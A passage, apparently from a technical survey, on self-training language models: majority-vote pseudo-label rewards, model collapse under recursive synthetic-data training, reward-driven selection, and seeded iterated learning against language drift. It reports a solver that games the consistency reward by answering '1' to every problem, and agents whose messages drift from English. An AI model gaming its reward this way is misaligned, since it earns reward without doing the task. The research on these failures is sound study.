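R-Zero's self-consistency reward may be the counterpart in proposer-solver training. It rewards the solver for matching the pseudo-label, which is the solver's own majority answer. Several groups have tested this reward on fixed sets of human-written problems, which separates its effects from those of a changing proposer.

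A solver asked how many divisors 360 has might answer 20 with probability 0.6 and the correct 24 with probability 0.4. In a typical sample of ten, six answers are 20 and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.6, so the update gives each wrong answer a weight of +0.4 and each correct answer a weight of −0.6, which makes the shared error more common.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far this can go. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a KL penalty towards the model as it stands at the start of the round. If training continued to its optimum with the pseudo-label held constant, the new probability would be

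p(new) = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer 20 rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97 over three such rounds. The average reward rises with it, while accuracy on the question falls from 0.40 to 0.03. A real update moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1, as long as the same answer keeps its majority and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. This process, called sharpening, strengthens a correct majority in the same way.

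Taking more votes does not help when the model prefers a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides voting errors into those caused by such a preference and those caused by an unlucky sample. More samples remove only the second kind. If a solver gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is wrong about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. If those preferences were reversed, the majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

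From the votes alone, a wrong answer with a large majority looks as reliable as a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply on harder benchmarks.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, gave this reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. At each step they took 16 problems, sampled 32 answers to each and rewarded agreement with the majority. Comparison runs used the true answers instead. They trained separate models on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME competitions and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They measured accuracy on competition problems held out of training.

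At its peak, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections. On MATH and AIME, it about matched training on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as in the run with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of that run's final level, and then collapsed. The run with true answers kept improving. Training on MATH, which is easier, also ended in collapse when it continued for more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

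Just as accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model, despite a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with stray words such as "espionage". This policy is optimal under the reward because, if all 32 answers to every question are 1, every answer matches the majority.

In the example of the divisors of 360, the solver converges on the wrong answer it already gave most often to that question. The DAPO run went further, because the solver's answer stopped depending on the question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that hard problems cause this sooner because consistency is then easier to learn than mathematics.

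He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Voting was among the slowest to degrade of the five self-generated rewards they tested. Some of the others, which reward the model for being confident, led to very short answers or repetitive text.

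To see how answers to individual problems change, they trained 25 copies of the model, each on a single problem, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its existing answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The experiment did not use a voting reward, but its results fit the sharpening account, which covers both kinds of reward.

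The same failure can occur when training includes a proposer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the data gate and found that the gap between a solver's agreement with itself and its accuracy reached about 1.0, the maximum.

### When voting helps

Voting works best when the model's preferred answers are already mostly right. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, which they could select without knowing the true answers. Training on this third did not collapse over three passes, and the model did about as well as one trained with true answers on all of DAPO. Stopping training before it collapsed also worked, and known answers for 1% of DAPO were enough to tell when performance peaked.

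The effect of majority voting also depends on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models with extra pretraining in mathematics improved under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science problems at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A Llama model benefited from voting after supervised training on worked reasoning, but not after supervised training on final solutions alone. Rahman and colleagues link this to how well a model's written steps support its answer.

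Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse, even when the labels do not improve. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each time. Runs with 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one run on 32 problems, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of them at the start and on all of them after 100 steps, but accuracy on other competition problems still improved.

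*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why that improvement is possible even though a wrong label contains no information about the right answer. Each update adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out.

One study compared the direction of an update based on flawed rewards with the direction given by true answers, using a score on which 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave a score of 1.011, which can exceed 1 because it is an estimate. Flipping the same share by a common rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones gave a score of 0.287. The errors of majority voting behaved like the random flips in all five models tested.

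Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with voting. At the start, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems, and by step 20 it was correct on 13 of those 66. Majority accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with voting, and to 84.5% after training with true answers. The runs were short, and errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

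Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They followed individual problems during training with voting and found that performance worsened on 21.6% of them, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For a small Llama model on MATH problems, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and 3.3% after the majority answer had settled.

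The two findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues measured results on problems the model trained on repeatedly, whereas Wilson and colleagues measured results on other problems after a short run. When a problem recurs, training has time to reinforce a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail in that situation, and also when the same misconception affects many problems.

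Proposer-solver training can avoid the repetition by supplying new questions, but it might make shared errors more likely. If the proposer writes many variants of a question the solver misunderstands, the resulting wrong labels would reinforce the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues drew their training problems from an existing collection, so their results don't show whether this happens.

R-Zero's gate also selects questions almost opposite to those that kept Shafayat and colleagues' runs stable. It rejects questions on which eight or more of ten answers agree, although the majority answer is most likely to be right on those questions. The rule makes sense as a way to find questions the model can still learn from, but it makes the labels less reliable, and R-Zero's label accuracy did fall during training.

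### Agreement with a partner and agreement with oneself

The picture game and majority voting both reward agreement within the training system, regardless of whether a person would understand the caption or whether the majority answer is true. The rewards can therefore rise while the captions become harder for people to understand or the answers become less accurate.

The picture game rewards agents only for real success at the task, because it checks their answers against the identity of the target, an outside check that majority voting lacks. If a speaker sent the same sentence in every round, its listener would have to guess, and the speaker's average reward would be zero. Any private code the agents develop must therefore still carry information about the pictures. Under majority voting, a solver earns the full reward by answering 1 to every question, and the solver in the DAPO run ended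 up doing this.

The solver also does not need a private code. Its sampled answers all come from the same model, given the same complete question, and the samples exchange no messages. Because they share the same weights, they tend to agree, even on mistakes. The answer 20 succeeds because it is a common error, whereas "Mike has a hat" succeeded through information the sentence did not express. False consensus therefore has a different mechanism from pragmatic drift, and the evidence for it comes from the voting experiments.

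Pragmatic drift could have a closer counterpart in the questions that the proposer writes. If a question asks how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10, a solver might consistently count both ends and answer 10, although the question could equally mean 8. R-Zero would then use 10 as the pseudo-label. If such questions became common, the text would remain fluent and the answers consistent, but a person might disagree with many of the labels. R-Zero's proposer is rewarded less directly than a speaker for developing shared readings, because its reward is highest when the solver's answers are evenly split. None of the voting experiments tested for this effect, because they used problems written by people.

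Lazaridou and colleagues froze the listener, and Shafayat and colleagues used a similar remedy, taking all pseudo-labels from the original model and keeping them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels. A constant answer no longer earned the full reward, because the labels did not change to match it. In Wilson and colleagues' setting, however, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but moved the model much less toward the true answers. Fixed labels also retain the original model's mistakes. If that model prefers 20 as the number of divisors of 360, the solver will keep earning reward for 20.

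## How rare cases disappear when models train on their own samples

Majority voting makes a solver's minority answers rarer by penalising them. Rare cases can also disappear when training uses no reward, because a finite sample can miss them. Research on model collapse starts from this fact, which can be shown with a model that only counts.

### An item with a probability of 1%

Suppose a model mentions herons in 1% of its sentences. The next model learns from a sample of 100 sentences written by the first, and its probabilities equal the frequencies in that sample. The chance that none of the 100 sentences mentions a heron is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the next model gives herons a probability of zero. They cannot return, because every later model learns only from its predecessor's output.

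If one sentence mentions a heron, the probability stays at 1% and the risk of loss in the next generation is unchanged. If two do, the probability rises to 2%, and the risk of loss in the next sample falls to 13%. Averaged over all possible samples, the probability stays at exactly 1% in every generation. But this average combines many runs in which herons vanish with a few in which they become common. Seddik, Chen and colleagues prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) that the loop always ends with a single item at probability 1, and that each item's chance of being that item equals its starting probability. Herons therefore have a 1% chance of displacing everything else and a 99% chance of disappearing.

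The speed of the process follows from the quantity p(1 − p), where p is the item's probability. It is largest at p = 1/2, and it is zero when the item is either absent or the only one left. In a sample of n, the item's frequency p′ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Therefore

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

With 100 samples per generation, the expected value falls by 1% each time and halves in about 69 generations. Seddik and colleagues derive the same factor for a whole vocabulary, measuring diversity as the probability that two random draws differ. This measure can understate early losses. After one generation it falls by only 1% on average, but an item with a starting probability of 1% has a 37% chance of disappearing.

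Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that an item occurring λ times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, while one that occurs three times is guaranteed only a 3% chance. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time, which is true of frequent words. They also tested their bounds on simple language models that learn which short word sequences occur in Wikipedia text and produce a million tokens per generation. The bounds closely matched the number of distinct tokens that survived.

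### The same loss in a bell curve

A normal (Gaussian) distribution can narrow over generations, although it has no separate items to lose. Suppose we fit each generation's mean and variance by maximum likelihood to n samples from the previous one. The variance estimate divides the sum of squared deviations by n, which on average gives (1 − 1/n) times the previous generation's variance. The expected variance therefore shrinks by the same factor as p(1 − p).

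Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance still goes to zero with probability 1, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations the variance takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n.

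Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, examined a case in which the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. After T generations, the expected squared error of the variance is

[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1] σ⁴,

where σ² is the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, this is about 6.2σ⁴ after 100 generations, and it grows without limit. At the same time, the probability that the variance lies below any given threshold, however small, approaches 1. A few runs with enormous variance dominate the average error, while the typical run loses nearly all its diversity.

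### Three sources of error and a language-model experiment

The heron example involves only finite sampling, one of the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues distinguish. The other two are limited model capacity and imperfect training. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent data with two peaks, however many samples it is fitted to. Even a model with enough capacity may miss the best fit, because the learning procedure is biased towards certain solutions or because its objective is not quite right.

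Limited capacity and imperfect training can either reduce the loss of rare cases or add to it. A neural network usually gives some probability to sentences missing from its training data, so a heron could reappear after a generation without one. But it can also give probability to sentences that nobody would write, and later generations then learn from those.

Shumailov and colleagues tested a real language model, Meta's small 125-million-parameter OPT-125m, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The pretrained model had a perplexity of 115 on the test articles, and training on the real articles reduced it to 34. The model then generated the next 64 tokens for each 64-token block of the training set, producing an artificial dataset of the same size for the next model. The researchers continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

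Perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points when the models trained for five passes with none of the original data. Performance got only slightly worse in a second version, which mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation and trained for ten passes. The retained data probably explain much of the difference, but the number of passes also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original data.

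The text changed in two ways. The original model assigned higher probability to later generations' text overall, as one would expect if unusual wording was disappearing. But later generations also produced some text that the original model would almost never write. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the original model continued with church architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition of this kind did not cause the decline. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

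These results show that a small language model deteriorates in such a loop, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism in the heron example. Beam search would remove some unusual wording even from an unlimited sample, and average perplexity does not show which rare words or facts were lost.

### What counts as collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some require the model's error on real data to rise, whether sharply, at all, or without limit. Others refer to changes in the model's output, such as vanishing variance, missing or merged groups, missing rare cases, and invented material. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

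| Outcome | What changes | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | The model produces almost the same output every time | Every sentence is about one bird |
| Loss of tails | Rare cases disappear while common ones remain | No sentence mentions herons, and the rest look normal |
| Worse scaling | Extra data improve the model less than real data would | Doubling the dataset reduces the error less than it used to |

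Researchers define collapse differently, so they can disagree about whether the same result shows it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but a later team cited the result as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

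Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to the language-model experiment. In the experiment's 2023 preprint, perplexity first rose, then fell and leveled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only because later models invented text that the first would not have produced, not because error grew without limit or rare cases vanished.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question how likely collapse is, because many of the alarming results assume that developers delete all data after each generation and train the next model only on fresh synthetic text. On the web, synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, and several studies found that the error stays bounded when this happens. For a counting model like the heron example, they estimate that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples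 multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. By this estimate, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything.

That calculation is a good reason to discount total collapse of web-trained models, but it does not apply to rare cases. The time to total collapse depends on the size of the whole dataset, whereas the survival of a rare fact depends on the number of examples of it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this distinction and expect models to lose some rare cases, though they say it is unclear how many or how fast. They also limit their argument to pretraining and acknowledge that other settings may differ. Self-play is one such setting, since a round may use thousands of generated problems rather than trillions of tokens.

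The dispute remains open. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse. Xie and Hu still call collapse generally irreversible, and inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that scaling may change, but consider it unknown how it would change under realistic conditions.

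Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that the process is fast enough to matter. They agree that variance takes very many generations to vanish, but found that the variety of generated images falls much sooner. They trained image generators called diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training images with generated ones after each generation. They measured novelty as the distance from each generated image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and this distance fell almost exponentially. A model that began with 32,768 real photographs made new images at first, but after several generations it could only copy its training images. With 1,024 photographs, the model copied from the start.

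The estimated entropy of the training images fell along with novelty and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the novelty score. Variance was a much poorer predictor of novelty because the images had gathered into many tight clusters that still covered about the same range, so their overall spread hardly changed. Someone who monitors the overall spread of generated problems could likewise miss a loss of variety if the problems cover all the usual topics but each topic has shrunk to a few templates.

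Recent theory identifies narrower conditions under which training on synthetic data causes collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that models trained by maximum likelihood on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided certain standard assumptions hold and the number of samples grows slowly with the number of generations. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model collapses if some chain of training data leads to it from a model without a stable source. A model that learns only from synthetic data can still avoid collapse if its teacher is stable.

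### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to predict these losses without running every generation. In their main experiments, each model learned from 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. They added random noise to some or all of the generated examples. They defined a rare group and, within it, a core of its most typical members. They counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds, the model produced core members at less than half their original rate.

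To make the forecast, they trained many models for a single generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measured what each model produced. They then calculated how the number of rare examples would change over six rounds. In one setting, the rare group made up 5% of the data and 40 of the 128 examples in each round were real. The forecast failure rate was 25.6%, and 26.4% of actual runs failed. With stronger noise on a quarter of the generated examples, the forecast rate was 50.2%, and 52.4% of runs failed.

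The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of model tested. The exception, with an error of 16.4 points, was a model whose behaviour kept changing between generations, so a single generation was a poor guide to later ones. A proposer might be hard to forecast for the same reason, since its reward changes as the solver learns.

Zhang and colleagues also found that counting the members of a rare group can be misleading. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had turned some other images into ones the classifier labelled as bags, and had made realistic bags less typical. These are small experiments with deliberately added noise, but a count of problems labelled "geometry" could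 be misleading in the same way if fewer of them were typical geometry problems.

### When a reward selects the samples

So far, chance has decided which items survive. In proposer-solver training, rewards and data gates also influence what the models learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a generational loop with such selection. The model produces K candidates, and a person picks one of them. An output x with reward r(x) is chosen with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. When K is very large, one round changes the probability of x to

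p(new) = p(old) × e^r(x) / average of e^r.

Suppose 1% of a model's questions are about geometry and have a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. The share of geometry questions rises to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. If the rewards are reversed, the share falls below 0.01% after five rounds. Selection therefore removes whatever scores low, even if it used to be common, whereas blind copying tends to lose whatever is rare.

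This is also the formula for majority voting with β = 1, where matching the majority earns a reward of 1. The two match because, as Ferbach and colleagues show, t rounds of selection with many candidates give the same result as maximising the reward with a KL penalty of strength 1/t towards the starting model, so the penalty weakens with each round. Imitating selected samples can therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning, although the model is trained on neither the reward nor the rejected samples. A small K slows the process, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round.

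The average of e^r rises in each round by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary, so the process stops only when every output earns the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the highest-reward outputs of the original distribution, in their original proportions. For example, if algebra and geometry questions both earned the maximum reward, and the model initially produced three algebra questions for each geometry question, it would keep that ratio. The proof assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, selection doesn't stop chance from changing the ratio between topics that earn equal rewards, so one of them could still disappear, as herons did.

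To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, it made 50,000 images, and they selected 2,500 using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator's output collapsed towards aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward did not favour any class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly unequal. Mixing real photographs into each round kept the shares roughly equal while the reward still rose.

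The second test is closer to what could go wrong in self-play. A reward for difficulty or consistency may favour some topics even though it isn't defined by topic. For example, suppose a proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. If the solver happens to succeed at that rate on one kind of word problem, the reward encourages the proposer to write more of that kind.

Small errors in the reward can have large effects too. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the analysis to people who differ in taste and choose inconsistently. Without a fixed reference distribution in the training mix, the loop still converges, but a limited change in the rewards can produce a quite different result. For example, if two topics have rewards of 1 and 1.01, the formula multiplies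 the odds in favour of the second by about 1.01 per round, which compounds to a factor of almost 150 over 500 rounds.

### When the selector knows only part of the range

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied selectors that have seen only part of the real data, such as a hospital that judges synthetic records by its own patients. They used the bell-curve model but kept all earlier data, including the original sample. Without selection, keeping this data prevents collapse, and with 100 samples per generation the expected variance levels off at about 98% of its original value. When they added only the generated samples closest to a target, the mean moved to the target and the variance went to zero, even though the original data stayed in the pool.

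The variance falls quickly at first, then more slowly, following a power law in the number of generations. Stricter selection can make the samples fit the target better while speeding up the loss of everything else. A filter meant to keep out bad data can therefore cause collapse if it measures quality by similarity to a narrow set of examples.

This result depends on the shape of the score. Qiao and colleagues assume a score with a single best point, which puts every other point at a disadvantage. A check that only tests whether a program runs gives every working program the same score, so it does not push the proposer towards any one of them. R-Zero's proposer reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, but very different questions can have that success rate. The theory therefore does not imply that a proposer must converge on one kind of question, though the proposer would converge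 if only one kind reliably reached the peak or if chance removed the others.

### Where the assumptions fail in self-play

Training may be meant to concentrate the solver's outputs. If the reward marks answers correctly, the highest-reward outputs for a question are the correct ones, and losing the others does no harm, although the solver may still lose some of its ways of reaching an answer. If the reward is based on the majority answer and that answer is wrong, the same process removes the correct answer.

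The theory fits the proposer even less well, because Ferbach and colleagues assume that each output has a fixed reward, while in R-Zero a question's reward depends on the current solver. If the proposer writes mostly geometry because the solver gets half of it right, the solver trains on geometry and improves, so those questions earn less. The proposer could then switch to a new topic or write harder geometry, and we can't tell which from the convergence proof.

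R-Zero's penalty for similar questions also makes a question's reward depend on the rest of the batch. A type of question becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common, which favours rarer types. Ferbach and colleagues' model has no such mechanism. How well the penalty works depends on whether the similarity measure recognises differently worded questions as the same type.

It is also unclear what would count as a stable source in Absolute Zero. The Python interpreter gives reliable outputs for the programs it receives but does not supply new ones, so the answers can stay correct while the range of problems narrows.

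Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the existing proposer each round, usually in small steps, rather than fitting a new model to the last batch. A type of question with a probability of 1 in 8,000 would be missing from about 37% of R-Zero's batches of 8,000 candidate questions, just as herons were missing from 37% of the samples of 100. But the proposer could still write questions of that type in the next round, unless training had made them too improbable to appear.

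## When imitating a model's own samples preserves a language

In the experiments on model collapse, language models deteriorated when each one imitated its predecessor's output. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, successfully used the same kind of imitation to protect English in the translation game. The theory of iterated learning, which researchers developed to explain how human languages change, can explain both results. It predicts that repeated imitation moves a language towards whatever its learners find easy to learn, and whether that does harm depends on what one wants to keep.

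### Languages that pass through a bottleneck

People learn a language from others who learned it in the same way. In 2001, Simon Kirby modelled this as a chain of learners. Each sees some utterances, infers a language that could have produced them, and produces new utterances for the next. No learner sees every possible sentence, so the language passes through a bottleneck of limited examples.

Suppose a language has separate words for five colours and five shapes. Someone who has learned those ten words can name all 25 combinations. If each combination had its own unrelated name, the learner would have to hear all 25, and any name missing from the examples would be lost. Kirby argued that learning from incomplete examples therefore favours compositional languages, in which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts.

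Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to language h before hearing anything. After hearing utterances d, it gives the language the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

and then picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities. The prior need not be an innate belief about language. Griffiths and Kalish use it for everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including experience in other domains and the quirks of a learning algorithm.

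Their main result takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the chance that the current learner speaks each language already equals the prior. The next learner then hears utterances d with probability P(d), the average of P(d | h) over the prior. The chance that it adopts language h is

Σ P(d) × P(d | h) P(h) / P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible utterances d. The distribution over languages therefore stays at the prior once it gets there. It also gets there from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any language to any other. The original utterances influence the chain once, while the prior acts on it in every generation.

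Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, here called A and B, that agree on half of all objects. Each learner hears a speaker respond to one object, and the speaker makes a mistake 5% of the time. Learners start with a prior probability of 60% for A. A response to an object on which the languages agree leaves that probability unchanged, a response typical of A raises it to 97%, and a response typical of B lowers it to 7%. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of adopting A is 36% for the first learner, 50% for the second, and 56% for the third, and it approaches 60%. If the first speaker uses A, the probability falls toward 60%.

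The result changes if learners always pick the most probable language. They then choose A whenever the evidence is uninformative, and in the long run 95% of learners speak A. This figure is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so a slight preference has as much effect as a strong one. The figure does depend on the examples, and if the languages agreed on only a tenth of objects, the share of A would settle at 76%. The bottleneck therefore affects the outcome for these learners, while for learners who sample it affects only how quickly the outcome is reached.

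### Why a prior changes the fate of rare items

The model that lost its herons had no prior, so once their count reached zero, it could not recover. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) analysed learners with and without a prior in a broad family of statistical models. Models fitted by maximum likelihood to their own samples also collapsed. Adding a prior, or even one outside example per generation, could prevent collapse, however large the model-generated sample was.

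A prior can prevent an item from being lost permanently without preserving its original frequency. *Neutral evolution* (2011) reports work by Reali and Griffiths on such a learner, which combines the observed counts with a prior and uses the average of the posterior. Suppose the prior is equivalent to two imaginary sentences, one with a heron and one without. After a sample of 100 sentences with no herons, the learner still gives herons a probability of 1/102, so they can return. But the prior also moves the expected share of heron sentences away from the original 1% and towards one half, closing about 2% of the gap in each generation.

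Jangjoo and colleagues also fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, with a prior that favoured small averages. The prior didn't stop the average from falling to zero and staying there. A small amount of outside data prevented this. They caution that large neural networks work in a very different regime from these models.

### Seeded iterated learning, step by step

Lu and colleagues returned to the translation game, in which agent A writes the English and agent B the German. They pretrained both agents, then repeated the following cycle.

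1. Copy the current agents, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the French-to-German task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher version of agent A translate French captions into English, choosing the most probable word at each position.
4. Train the student version of agent A to imitate those translations for 200 steps.
5. Train the student version of agent B for 300 steps to produce correct German from the student's messages, while agent A stays frozen.
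6. Discard the teachers and start again from the updated students.

The method is called seeded iterated learning (SIL) because the student keeps what it has learned, whereas earlier work with neural networks started each new learner from scratch. Lu and colleagues also tried returning the student to the pretrained model each cycle, but the German score soon stopped improving. Since neural networks generalise less well than Kirby's idealised learners, the researchers created the bottleneck by limiting the number of imitation steps rather than the number of examples.

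| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood of the English | Correct picture retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Only agent B | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Both agents together | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Both together, with a length limit | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

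Ordinary joint training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points. Lu and colleagues report a 10.2-point drop in English BLEU, but their detailed results show a fall from 29.39 to 14.50, nearly 15 points. SIL raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. Supervised self-play, which kept training on human translations, came close to SIL at its middle setting, scoring 27.35 for German and 29.73 for English.

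The last two columns show that SIL's English became more typical but did not describe the pictures any better. A separate language model, trained on picture captions, assigned higher probability to SIL's messages than to the pretrained agent's. But a model that used the message to choose the right picture out of 20 was no more accurate than before. Later work found that SIL fits human text less well, and combined SIL with human data.

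SIL still handled unusual words poorly. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent had already mistranslated this caption as "a man named after a rock man", so imitation had no good translation to preserve.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. When people could see the French, they preferred SIL to ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons and to the pretrained agent in 60%. When they saw only the English, they preferred SIL to the pretrained agent in 41%. Neither difference from the pretrained agent was statistically significant.

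### Why the imitation step works

SIL protected the agents' English only while its cycle continued. When the researchers stopped SIL after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. SIL had to keep undoing the drift because it had not brought the agents to a point where English was stable under the task reward.

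In most cycles, the student's messages after imitation were more probable as English than those of the teacher it had copied. SIL's English also became more predictable than it was before the game. Passing on too little of the teacher's drift in 200 steps of imitation would explain slower drift, but not this improvement. The better score could partly reflect adaptation to the style of captions, so it doesn't measure only the learner's bias towards English.

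Lu and colleagues tested the bottleneck in a toy game where the correct language was a fixed list of words for the properties of objects. Even very long imitation did little harm when the student imitated the teacher's chosen words, but longer imitation lowered the language score when the student copied the teacher's full probability distribution over words.

Suppose a teacher gives "child" a probability of 0.6 and "punk" 0.4 for the same picture. A student trained only on the teacher's most probable word sees "child" and never "punk", whereas one trained on the full distribution also learns the 0.4 for "punk". But if "punk" had reached 0.6, the first student would see only "punk". Training on the most probable word therefore removes drift only while the drifted word is less probable than the original, which is a reason to keep the teacher's task training short. In the toy game, too much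 task training before each imitation phase did lower the language score. The researchers didn't report the full-distribution test for the translation game.

Existing theory does not guarantee that SIL will work. Lu and colleagues cite *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016), which shows that a chain of Bayesian learners can stay near its starting language if each training session is longer than the last. If the sessions are all the same length, the chain soon stops learning anything new. SIL uses sessions of fixed length, and Lu and colleagues warn that longer imitation might make the student overfit.

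### Where the learner's preferences match English

SIL and the loops that lead to model collapse both push a model towards what it learns easily. A network trained on English can imitate most ordinary English more easily than a partly developed private code, so in SIL this push largely corrects the drift. A collapse loop has no such drift to correct, and the push instead removes rare words and facts that were part of the original language.

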